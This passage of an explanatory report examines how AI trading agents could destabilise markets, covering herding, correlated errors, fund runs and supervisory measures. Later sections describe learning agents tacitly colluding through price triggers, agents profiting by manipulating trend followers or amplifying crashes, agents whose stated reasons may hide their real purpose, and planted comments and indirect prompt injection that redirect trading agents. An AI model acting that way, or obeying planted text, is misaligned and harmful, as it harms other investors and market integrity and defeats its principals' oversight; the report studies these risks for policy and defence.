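Even with the data, a model may use them incorrectly. Chen and Glasserman (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, trained small language models on millions of sequences of orders from a simulated market. Between 95.5% and 99.4% of the sequences the models generated obeyed the market's rules. But the models' forecasts depended on how the order book had reached its current state, although that history made no difference in this market. In one example, a model gave a particular buy order a 27.8% chance after one history and a 0.2% chance after another, even though both led to the same book.

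A simple frequency table built from the same data made almost no such errors, so the data contained what the models needed. The table had one advantage: it received the current state of the order book directly, while the models had to work it out from past orders. A feed that shows the book would remove part of that difficulty.

*What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (Acero, 2026) reports a more favourable result for similar small models. The models learned from order flow alone to recognise a simulated market's hidden conditions, including the mix of trend followers, market makers and other traders. In the simplest market, their forecasts were practically as good as the best possible ones. This is strong evidence that training on orders can teach a model something about who is trading.

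The success depended on variety in the training data. A model trained on one set of market conditions had a forecasting loss of 3.57 in new conditions, where the best possible loss was 1.34. With the total amount of data held constant, the gap closed only when the data covered about 256 sets of conditions. Real markets have had few crises like the one in gilts, so more data from calm years would probably not help much. Both studies used small models built for one task, and a large general model might do better or worse.

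Facts about debt are the hardest to obtain. Acero's simulated traders differed in strategy, but none could face a collateral call. In a real market, a fund that plans to keep its gilts and a fund that will have to sell them if yields rise another half point can trade identically until yields rise that far. No data vendor can sell a complete record of the funds' loans, and the funds have good reason to keep the details private, because a rival that knew them could sell first.

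A supervisor may be able to collect some information about who else owns an asset and how they paid for it, but a trading firm usually has to act without it. The firm's AI agent can still hold less of an asset when this information is missing, and keep enough cash to avoid being forced to sell.

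## What happens when many traders rely on similar models

A trading firm that can't see who else holds an asset usually can't see who else uses its model either. Suppose 500 funds, each with its own LLM trading agent, own shares in the drug maker, and all 500 agents sell within minutes of the failed trial. This could happen for three reasons, though many people would call it herding.

When many trading agents sell after bad news about a company's drug, they may be copying one another. Each sees the price falling, infers that other traders know something, and sells regardless of its own reading of the news. Or each agent may read the announcement separately and correctly conclude that the company is worth less. Or they may all make the same mistake. For example, if the company had sold most of its rights to the drug after the models' training cutoffs, every agent whose prompt didn't mention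 the sale would overestimate the damage.

Traders can act alike because they copy one another, react the same way to news, or share an error. Only copying requires them to observe one another, through their trades or through the price. If many traders react the same way to accurate news, the price moves quickly to where it should be, although so many orders at once may exhaust the available liquidity. A shared error moves the price to the wrong level and leaves few traders to correct it.

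The distinction between correlated trading and copying matters for policy. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the US securities regulator 13 questions about AI trading agents. The questions covered both "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior", so evidence that agents rarely copy one another would answer only part of what the Democrats asked.

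### Errors that do not average out

If traders make independent mistakes, some buy too much and others too little, and the mistakes largely cancel out. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross and colleagues calculated how much the mistakes still cancel out when they are correlated.

They split each agent's trade into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the asset's price and its fair value, so it pushes the price towards fair value. The other part, called the error here, covers everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to the tone of a commentary. It isn't always a mistake, since an agent that is short of cash may sensibly buy less. Suppose there are N agents, each agent's error has a variance of σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. Then:

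variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second doesn't depend on N, so adding agents can't bring the total below it.

In the experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The first term is therefore 0.011 divided by N.

| Number of agents | Variance with correlated errors | Variance if errors were independent |
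|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Increasing the number of these agents from 10 to 1,000 barely reduces the variation in their average error. The average error of 1,000 agents still varies about as much as the average error of two independent agents.

These figures come from seven models that each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, removed each model's response to the gap, and measured how strongly the remaining errors were correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was stronger in more capable pairs. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by ratings from Chatbot Arena,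 a site where people compare models' answers. The test scores and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation between pairs. With Arena ratings in place of test scores, the figure was just under half.

The cause is unknown. Better models may detect the same patterns because their training data overlap, or training them to give answers that people prefer may make them more alike. The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness in a model's replies, so the errors in single trades would probably be less correlated.

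Agents whose trades are correlated can still make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset, whose fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. LLM agents received a noisy estimate of the fair value and traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to fair value as LLM agents replaced random traders. When only LLM agents remained, the average gap was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did better because it placed larger orders for a given gap.

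The benefit disappeared when the agents shared false information. In another version, every agent read eight comments per round, all saying that the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. In a market of LLM agents alone, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the models, moved the price in the right direction. When the comments were neutral, all of the models' orders did.

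The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because random traders don't read comments. Human investors who saw the same eight comments might also have done badly. The comments also contained an instruction, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions. It still shows a danger that the variance formula leaves out. The formula describes errors that average zero over time, but a false belief held by every agent shifts that average, and each extra agent adds to the money traded on that belief.

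### Evidence that AI agents copy less than people

In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify volatility, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). That September two Fed economists, Hansen and Lee, published an experiment whose results point the other way, at least on whether AI traders copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), they gave four language models a task that 32 finance professionals in London had performed in an earlier study.

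The asset in this experiment is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who would buy on a good hint and sell on a bad one is using the hint, while one who would make the same trade either way is ignoring it, perhaps to follow the crowd. The price adjusts fully to each trade in one version of the experiment and slowly in the other, because the market maker there doubts that the traders know anything.

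| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Price adjusts fully** | | |
| Would follow either hint | 46% | 61% |
| Would make the same trade on either hint | 19% | 9% |
| **Price adjusts slowly** | | |
| Would follow either hint | 51% | 97% |
| Would make the same trade on either hint | 12% | 0% |

Even in the 9% of cases where the models ignored their hints, they traded against the crowd.

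The models' reason for not herding is less reassuring, because in nearly two-thirds of their explanations they worked out the asset's value from the hint alone and ignored the information in earlier trades. In one session, the price had fallen from 50 to 15.52 after a run of sales, but an agent with an unfavorable hint still bought because the hint alone implied a value of 30. When the price adjusted slowly, following the crowd would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions, but the models never did so in those cases. After Hansen and Lee told them when copying would be profitable, they copied in 47% of decisions. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could bring back some of the herding that the untuned models avoided.

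In the same study, the original hints were white for good and blue for bad. When the researchers used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time, although its instructions explained the colours. A thousand copies of that model would all have made the same losing trade, even without seeing one another's trades. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the change.

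Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, as ignoring private information to follow the market, and leave the effects of shared models to other research. They suggest that AI might make reactions to news more varied, but their experiment can't support this because it gave the traders different hints. The experiment is good evidence that these four models did not blindly follow other traders when they had information of their own. Ouyang and Sui's agents, by contrast, predicted that recent price rises would continue, which amounts to following other traders through the price.

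### A run on a fund

Investors' decisions can also depend on what they expect others to do. When many people withdraw money from a fund, it may have to sell assets at a loss to pay them, and the investors who stay bear that loss. An investor who thinks the fund's assets are sound may therefore still withdraw their money if they expect others to.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a research bulletin from the European Central Bank, compared how two kinds of AI investor handle this problem. The working paper behind the bulletin, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, gives the details. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom decide whether to redeem, meaning to take their money out. Redeeming pays 1. For an investor who stays,

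payoff = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who redeem. The 1.25 means that the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1.

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should therefore stay only if fewer than 20 others are likely to redeem. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the better choice depends on how many others redeem.

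One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action pays. The other group consisted of 30 copies of DeepSeek R1, a language model, with identical prompts. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at the same point, a θ of about 0.56. At a θ of 0.55, some of the language models predicted that the others would stay, and stayed themselves. Others redeemed, either because they predicted withdrawals or as a precaution against the worst case.

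This happened even though the researchers had chosen the setting that minimises randomness. Tiny numerical differences between runs led the same model to different beliefs, so traders using the same model may still make different decisions when a problem has more than one reasonable answer.

The researchers then added a risk of default by making the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The language models' decisions barely changed, but the Q-learning investors redeemed even when the fund was so strong that staying was better whatever the others did. Anand and colleagues attribute these redemptions to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

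The effect comes from how Q-learning updates its estimates. After each attempt, the software moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. If θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, staying pays 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row would cut an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The chance that the next five attempts all end in default is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate is too low, the investor mostly redeems and rarely collects the evidence that would correct it. Each investor who redeems also lowers the payoff for those who stay. The Q-learning investors all ended up making the same mistake without ever seeing one another's choices.

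Private information made the language models' reasoning uniform. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, all 30 adopted the same rule of redeeming if their estimate fell below a threshold. With the true θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, because their estimates differed. The total amount withdrawn also became easier to predict.

These results come from one language model making a single decision, with the payoff formula in its prompt. An LLM trading agent that reads about its own past losses before each decision might become too cautious, much as the Q-learning investors did. Anand and colleagues suggest that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI tools. For a fund manager, the kind of AI customers use seems to matter as much as how many use it.

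### Automated rules that sell together

Many portfolios also have rules that trigger automatic sales when prices become more volatile or losses reach a limit. These rules may matter more than the models' advice, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), which simulates a market where AI advisers manage money for many clients.

The simulated market has 20 large US shares, with daily returns resampled from 1990 to 2022. Each client's adviser forms a view of the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. Half the clients have a rule that cuts their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% have one that halves their holdings after a 15% loss. The advisers' trades move prices according to a version of the square-root rule. The advisers are formulas, not language models, but Kohli based the correlation between different models' views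 on Ross and colleagues' estimate.

Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trading pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was 0.62% when AI advisers managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by traditional automated advisers that used the same views and reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. Overall volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed these falls.

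The number of model providers made no measurable difference to these market-wide falls. If every adviser comes to prefer one bank to another, money moves from the second bank's shares to the first's, and the market as a whole barely changes. By contrast, a rule that responds to volatility sells everything at once. But shared views did cause crowding in individual shares.

Kohli then tried several remedies, with AI advisers managing 5% of the market:

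| Change | Effect on the size of the market-wide fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one with 80% of clients | No measurable change |
| More personalised views | Up to +6% |
| Random noise added to each adviser's views | Up to +12% |
| Large trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the advisers' share of daily trading in stressed markets | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
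| Spread trades, a cap and different settings together | −63% |

Giving advisers different settings worked best for rules based on volatility. All advisers face the same rise in volatility, but with different targets they don't all respond at the same time or to the same extent. For rules based on losses, spreading out the trades worked better, because clients with different portfolios already reached the loss limit at different times, so varying the limit added less. Using both remedies together had no measurable cost to clients, who all kept some form of risk limit.

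The danger was greatest in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with AI advisers managing 10% of the market, the advisers deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedy reduced that effect to 2.5 points. In the slower decline of 2022, the advisers made no clear difference to the final low.

### Measuring the problem without collecting client data

A supervisor can't observe every adviser's settings, so Kohli proposes an index that uses only totals and public prices:

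fragility index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √q / (1 − κ)

Y is the multiplier in the square-root rule, σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the typical size of the AI advisers' net daily trading as a share of normal volume. κ measures feedback, meaning how much further the advisers' selling pushes the price after an initial fall. If Y is 1, volatility is 1%, q is 4% and there is no feedback, the index is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 20. If each 1% fall causes selling that pushes the price down another 0.2%, κ is 0.2 and the index rises to 25.

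To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 markets with randomly chosen settings. He used the index from the first two and a half years of each market to forecast how severe market-wide falls would be in the next two and a half. In the 80 markets set aside for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in severity. The advisers' share of the market explained 23%, the correlation of their views explained 12%, and the concentration of providers explained none. The feedback term added almost nothing.

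The forecasts were still rough, with an average error of 0.39 percentage points when the median fall was 0.87%. The formula also comes from the same theory as the simulator, so a good result in simulation is only weak evidence that the index would work in a real market.

No single firm could calculate the index, because it depends on trading across all platforms. But the platforms would not need to share any client's trades. The same approach can measure how far clients' trades are correlated. Each platform divides every client's net trade by its usual size, so that the results average zero and have a variance of 1, and then adds them up. For N clients with an average correlation of ρ, the combined total S satisfies

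average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

With 1,000 clients and no correlation, the average of S² is 1,000, so the total S is typically about 32 in either direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the average is 500,500 and the total is typically about 707. Dividing N², the square of the number of clients, by the average of S² gives the number of independent traders that would behave like the whole group. That number is 1,000 with no correlation and about 2 with a correlation of 0.5.

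The platforms could combine their totals through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the sum but not each platform's contribution, and add random noise to protect individual clients. In Kohli's test with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise changed the estimate by a median of 0.2%. The practical problems would be harder, because the platforms would have to agree on which trades count as AI-driven, and a supervisor would learn nothing about firms that did not take part.

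### Why the studies give different answers

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments gave agents different information. Hansen and Lee gave every trader a separate hint, so agents that relied on their own information often traded differently. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same comments, so similar reasoning led to similar orders. With private estimates, even the copies of DeepSeek R1 divided almost evenly, though they all reasoned alike.

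The effect of a shared opinion also depends on the number of assets. In a market with one asset, such as the one Ross and colleagues used, a shared opinion has to move that asset's price. In Kohli's market of 20 shares, it mostly moves money from some shares to others. If real models tended to share opinions about the whole market, such as "sell all shares", the choice of provider could matter more than Kohli's main results suggest.

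Each answer also depends on a simulation or a laboratory game. Xia and colleagues note a lack of studies on how large numbers of agents collectively affect markets, so nobody yet knows which of these conditions real markets most resemble.

### Whether several providers would help

Firms can limit the damage from a problem at one AI company by using models from several. Kohli gave one provider's advisers a falsely gloomy view of the market for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider's advisers got the same false view, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, however many providers there were.

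It is less certain whether models from different companies make different mistakes in ordinary conditions. Ross and colleagues found no significant link between a shared provider and correlated errors, and they conclude that adding providers does not address the main cause. The evidence is weak because their appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of those include only three pairs from the same company. They could easily have missed even a large effect. Their theory also allows for a partial benefit, because mixing models would remove errors specific to one company's models but not errors caused by shared information.

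Wang and Saxena tested this more directly with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held 300 shares and read an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. Without the report, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

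The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that followed these patterns. The false report made the price fall by at least 5% in every run, whether the agents used one model or a mixture of all three. When a crash began with other traders, the price fell 9.2% without any agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 12.8% with the mixture. Using several models therefore limited the fall only when the models disagreed.

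Varying the agents' timing helped more with the false report. In the main experiment, every agent decided once every four minutes. When each agent had its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs. But 600 agents still caused one in 97% of runs, so varied timing raises the number of agents needed for a crash but does not prevent one.

A mixture of models can also spread instability, as the bubbles in the mixed market of *Machine Spirits* showed. Even when traders use a variety of models, most orders may come from one model family. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. When they added explanatory text to an announcement of job cuts, agents using models from the French company Mistral traded at 75% of their opportunities instead of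 14%, and their share of all orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. The researchers did not measure the effect on prices. A supervisor who counted only the installed models would have seen three equal groups both times. Counting the orders each model produces, especially just after important news, would give a better picture of the market's variety.

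## Collusion, manipulation and planted information

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agents that deepened crashes had treated a false report as true or sold because the price was falling. An agent can also harm a market while predicting it accurately. If its only goal is profit, it may learn that it earns more when prices stay wrong or other investors panic, and a better understanding of the market would then make it more dangerous.

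### How algorithms can collude without communicating

Economists call an outcome collusive when competitors compete less aggressively and so earn more than they would under full competition. Companies usually need an agreement to do this, because each could gain by competing harder. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading algorithms can reach collusive outcomes without agreement, communication or intent.

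Dou and colleagues used learning algorithms as traders, not language models. Yang (2025), in slides discussing their paper, identifies the algorithm as Q-learning, the simple trial-and-error method that some of the fund investors in *Ex Machina* also used. The algorithms trade repeatedly in a version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 market model. A few informed traders know something about what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all the orders and sets the price from that. A large informed order therefore reveals information by moving the price towards the true value, which reduces the profit on every share. Dou and colleagues first worked out in theory when informed traders could collude, then replaced those traders with learning algorithms.

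In a simplified example, two traders know that a share priced at £100 is worth £112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by £1, and both pay the final price.

| What the traders buy | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 shares each (collusion) | £106 | £18,000 each |
| 4,000 shares each (competition) | £108 | £16,000 each |
| One buys 4,500, the other 3,000 | £107.50 | £20,250 and £13,500 |

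The traders earn the most together if each buys 3,000 shares. But either could make an extra £2,250 in that round by buying 4,500. If both compete, they earn £16,000 each.

Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms can overcome this temptation through a price trigger. Suppose each trader responds to any price above £106 by buying 4,000 shares in each of the next two rounds. A trader who bought extra shares would gain £2,250 at first but lose £4,000 in profit over those two rounds. The traders don't need to exchange messages, because each can infer from the price what the other did. The algorithms learn to use the trigger by trial and error, without being programmed to. It works only when there is little noise trading. Otherwise, noise trading often pushes the price above £106, and the traders can't tell whether a rival has bought more.

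With heavy noise trading, the algorithms can still reach a collusive result through a bias in how they learn, which Fair Observer describes as "homogenized learning biases". Suppose noise traders randomly push the price up or down by £2 while the rival buys 3,000 shares. An order for 4,500 shares then earns either £11,250 or £29,250, an average of £20,250, while an order for 3,000 earns £12,000 or £24,000, an average of £18,000. But if an algorithm moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, three unlucky rounds in a row cut its estimate for the larger order from £20,250 to about £17,800, below its £18,000 estimate for the smaller one. It may return to large orders after bad luck with small ones, but profits from large orders vary more, so it is more likely to abandon them and never correct its low estimate. This resembles the hot stove effect in the fund experiment. If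 both algorithms learn in the same way, both tend to settle on small orders, which looks like cooperation although neither punishes the other.

Collusion also makes prices less informative. In the example, competition moves the price from £100 to £108, but collusion moves it only to £106, halfway to £112. Anyone who sells to the two traders gets £2 less per share, and anyone who uses the price to judge the company learns less. Dou and colleagues conclude that AI collusion undermines both competition and market efficiency.

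These results come from a simulation, and Q-learning usually needs a very large number of rounds in stable conditions to learn. Real traders face changing markets, more rivals and algorithms of many designs, which should make collusion harder. The results also don't apply directly to LLM trading agents, most of which don't adjust their parameters after each trade. An LLM agent that keeps notes on past trades could still learn that large orders lead to smaller profits. Its training data may also include accounts of price wars, in which case it might not need thousands of rounds to learn the advantage of placing smaller orders.

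### Profiting from investors who chase rising prices

Colluding traders slow a price's movement toward its correct level, and traders who plan ahead might profit by pushing it away from that level. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) features Goldstein and Dou and reports new research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

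The idea is older than AI trading. In 1990 the economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann modelled speculators who buy early because they expect trend followers to buy later. Suppose a share is worth £100, there is no news, and every 1,000 shares bought or sold move the price by £1.

1. On Monday two speculators buy 1,000 shares each, at an average of £101, and the price rises to £102.
2. On Tuesday trend followers notice the rise and buy 4,000 shares, at an average of £104, and the price reaches £106.
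3. On Wednesday the speculators sell their 2,000 shares at an average of £105.

The speculators make £8,000. When the price returns to £100, the trend followers have lost £16,000, and half of that goes to the people who traded with both groups.

The speculators have to coordinate because either could spoil the plan. If one buys 1,000 shares on Monday and the other sells 1,000 because the share is worth no more than £100, the price doesn't move and the trend followers don't buy. Both also have to overpay at first in order to profit two days later. An algorithm that considered only the next trade would not do this. The strategy requires forecasting other investors' behaviour well, so an agent that passes a test of understanding may be better at it than one that fails.

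The Wharton finding concerns informed AI speculators in general and is not evidence that LLM trading agents behave this way. The closest result for a language model is from *Machine Spirits*, where Gemini 3 Flash profited by following a trend, but it had no partner and other models had started the trend. Language models could also lose money to such a strategy, because it exploits the belief that recent price rises will continue, and Ouyang and Sui's agents held that belief.

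### Hall's warning

On 11 November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's *Speeches* page lists the talk as *Principals and Agents*. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent. The standard worry is that the agent will pursue its own aim, or pursue the principal's aim in a way the principal would not accept.

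One badly chosen goal could lead a trading agent to cause three kinds of harm. Suppose a firm tells its agent to maximise profit within fixed risk limits. Without breaching those limits, the agent can earn more by holding back its orders while rivals do the same, which is collusion. It can also profit by selling into a falling market, making the fall worse, and then buying back more cheaply. If it is a market maker, it can avoid losses by withdrawing its quotes as soon as prices become volatile, when other traders most need someone to trade with.

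Hall described part of this danger in May 2024, in *Monsters in the deep?*. Milliken (2024) reports in *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* that Hall said neural networks could "learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock", and that firms must avoid AI strategies that seek to profit from instability.

The evidence for these warnings is uneven. The Wharton simulations support the warning about collusion, at least for reinforcement learning. On volatility, Wang and Saxena's agents deepened a simulated crash, but they had no plan to profit from it. The evidence on liquidity is the weakest. Trading stopped in Vidler and Walsh's simulated bond market because the agents were reluctant to trade, but a real market maker earns money from trading and would have more reason to continue.

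### False news and planted text

An agent with a harmless goal can still do damage if someone deceives it. False news can mislead it about the world, and planted text can change what it tries to do. An LLM receives its owner's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Wang and Saxena cite evidence that it still works against models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 families.

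Understanding the market offers little protection against false news. An agent that reads a false report that a company is under investigation may reason well and still make a harmful trade, because selling the shares could be sensible if the report were true. To avoid this, the agent has to check where the report came from and whether other sources confirm it.

Wang and Saxena's September 2026 study also tested its three language models on historical hoaxes. All three sold their whole position after reading a fake press release about Emulex, an American technology company. The release had cost Emulex's shareholders $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. It fooled many people at the time, so the result does not show that language models are more gullible than human traders. More capable models are also available, and an agent with the time and tools to check a story might do better.

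In the simulated market, a fake headline did damage because many agents each sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline, but automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes. Private investors could now plausibly run the number of agents needed. Robinhood, a US broker, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, though Wang and Saxena don't say how many use the same model or could own the same share.

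The researchers also examined 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers described an agent that both traced a report to its source and checked it against other sources before trading. Seven of the designs came with code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the language model. The code for four of the seven lacked a component described in the paper or documentation, such as QuantAgent's risk agent.

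These findings apply more to published designs than to agents trading real money. None of the seven releases included the software that sends orders, and a firm that adds it may also add limits. The ratings also involved a good deal of judgement. The researchers' separate ratings of the code matched their ratings of the papers in only 39 of 63 cases. But anyone who copies one of these designs and connects it to a broker should assume that the safeguards are missing.

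If agents read one another's messages, planted text may also spread from a compromised agent to others. The outbreak grows if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average, so with ten readers per agent, a success rate above 10% per reader is enough. Wang and Saxena calculate from published success rates that with ten readers, an outbreak could start even among copies of the frontier model that resisted best in one benchmark. They did not observe an outbreak, and their result depends on agents sharing a channel, which competing trading firms have good reason to avoid.

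### Whose intent counts

A person who plants a false story to profit from the resulting fall in price has plainly manipulated the market, even if every seller is an AI agent. The law is harder to apply when nobody intended the harm and a model chose the trades.

Much of US market-abuse law depends on the trader's state of mind. The main anti-fraud rule for securities requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, although many courts accept extreme recklessness. In futures markets, the ban on spoofing covers orders that a trader places intending to cancel them before execution. The main US law against cartels requires an agreement. The UK and EU rules on market manipulation rely more on effects, so an order that gives a misleading signal about a price can break them without proof of intent. Criminal cases are generally harder to bring without such proof.

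Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be collusion without agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about the legal meaning of "collusion". Dou also wrote in an earlier summary of the research that the algorithms don't need the explicit coordination that violates antitrust rules. But an investor who sells at £106 instead of £108 loses £2 whether or not the conduct is legally collusion. Brown's objection is strongest against the learning bias, where each algorithm is just trading cautiously, which is legal. A price trigger is harder to defend as ordinary caution because it punishes a rival for competing.

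The most conservative way to establish intent is to look for it in the people who built or ran the agent. This works if they told the agent to move prices, or noticed that it was doing so and left it running. But it rewards ignorance, because prosecutors will find it harder to prove intent at a firm that never reads its agent's logs.

Courts could instead treat the AI agent like an employee and hold the firm responsible for the agent's conduct, so that a firm couldn't escape liability by delegating to software. But a company's intent normally comes from the people who act for it, and courts don't recognise an AI agent as having a state of mind to attribute to the firm. If courts attribute only the conduct, the firm is liable no matter how careful it was.

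Regulators could also try to infer a purpose from the agent itself. If an LLM agent writes that it is buying so that trend followers will push the price up, that would be strong evidence of a manipulative purpose. A harmless explanation is much weaker evidence of a harmless purpose, because an agent's stated reason may not be what produced the trade. A Q-learning trader gives no reasons at all. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that people may be unable, even in principle, to translate an AI agent's decision rule into human concepts, which would make a misaligned goal undetectable.

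In simple cases, it seems possible to test whether an agent's purchase depends on how trend followers will react. A tester could remove the trend followers from a simulated market and see whether the agent still buys. If it stops, the purchase depended on their reaction, even if the agent wrote down a different reason. A court would still have to decide whether this amounts to intent, and an agent might behave differently in a simulation than in a real market.

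Lawmakers could also drop the intent requirement and judge trading only by its effect. But a large honest sale moves the price too, so the rule would need another way to distinguish it from manipulation. To judge collusion by its effect, the supervisor would have to know what the price would have been under competition. Dou and colleagues could calculate that price because they had designed the market, but nobody can observe it in a real market.

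A duty of care avoids some of these problems because liability depends on whether the firm tested and monitored its agent properly. Hall suggested a similar approach in a 2024 speech, warning that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Regulators are still considering who should be responsible for autonomous agents, Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reported after Breeden's June speech.

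A duty of care is probably the most workable way to deal with harm that one firm could have foreseen. It is much weaker against collusion, because collusion emerges only when agents from different firms trade with one another, and no firm can test its agent against a rival's. In the example with the £112 share, each firm's records would show an agent that placed modest orders, made a steady profit and never breached a limit.

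## Language models as early-warning signals

Some dangers don't appear in any single firm's records because they build up across a whole market. Supervisors therefore look for early-warning signals, measurements meant to show when market stress is becoming more likely. Most existing signals use prices, trading volumes and debt. Language models might improve on these signals because they can process far more text than a supervisor's staff can read, and because their answers may show how the trading firms that use them will react to news.

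### Three signals and what each could detect

In news reading, a model scores articles and company filings by how much trouble they describe. It can detect any threat people have written about, such as a war or a failing bank, but not facts that nobody has published, such as how much cash the LDI funds had left in September 2022. Coverage also tends to grow once trouble has started, so the score may rise too late.

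To get a forecast, the supervisor asks the model for a probability, such as the chance that the thirty-year gilt yield will rise by a percentage point within a month. The model can take several pieces of evidence into account, and the supervisor can later check how accurate its probabilities were. But someone has to think of the right question. In the summer of 2022, probably few people outside the pensions industry would have asked about collateral calls on LDI funds.

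The supervisor measures model agreement by giving many models the same news and recording what each would buy or sell. Suppose 30 models usually split about 18 to 12 on whether to sell long-dated bonds, and one week 29 of them would sell. If trading firms use similar models, their orders may crowd onto one side of the market, whether or not the models are right. But the models may agree only because the news is clear. The count also doesn't show how much money follows the models' advice, which is why Kohli's fragility index uses the volume of AI-driven trading. The evidence for this signal is still indirect and comes mostly from studies of how often models make the same errors.

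### Forecasting market stress at the BIS

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published two studies in 2025 that forecast market stress with machine learning. In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) built measures of stress for the US markets in government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term loans, based on problems such as poor liquidity. They forecast these measures with random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, and used no language model. The forecasts covered the whole range of possible outcomes, including the worst. Their errors were up to 27% smaller than those of standard models that use only a measure's own past values, and the advantage was largest 3 to 12 months ahead. The most useful predictors included how easily traders could borrow and how far investors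 had overextended themselves.

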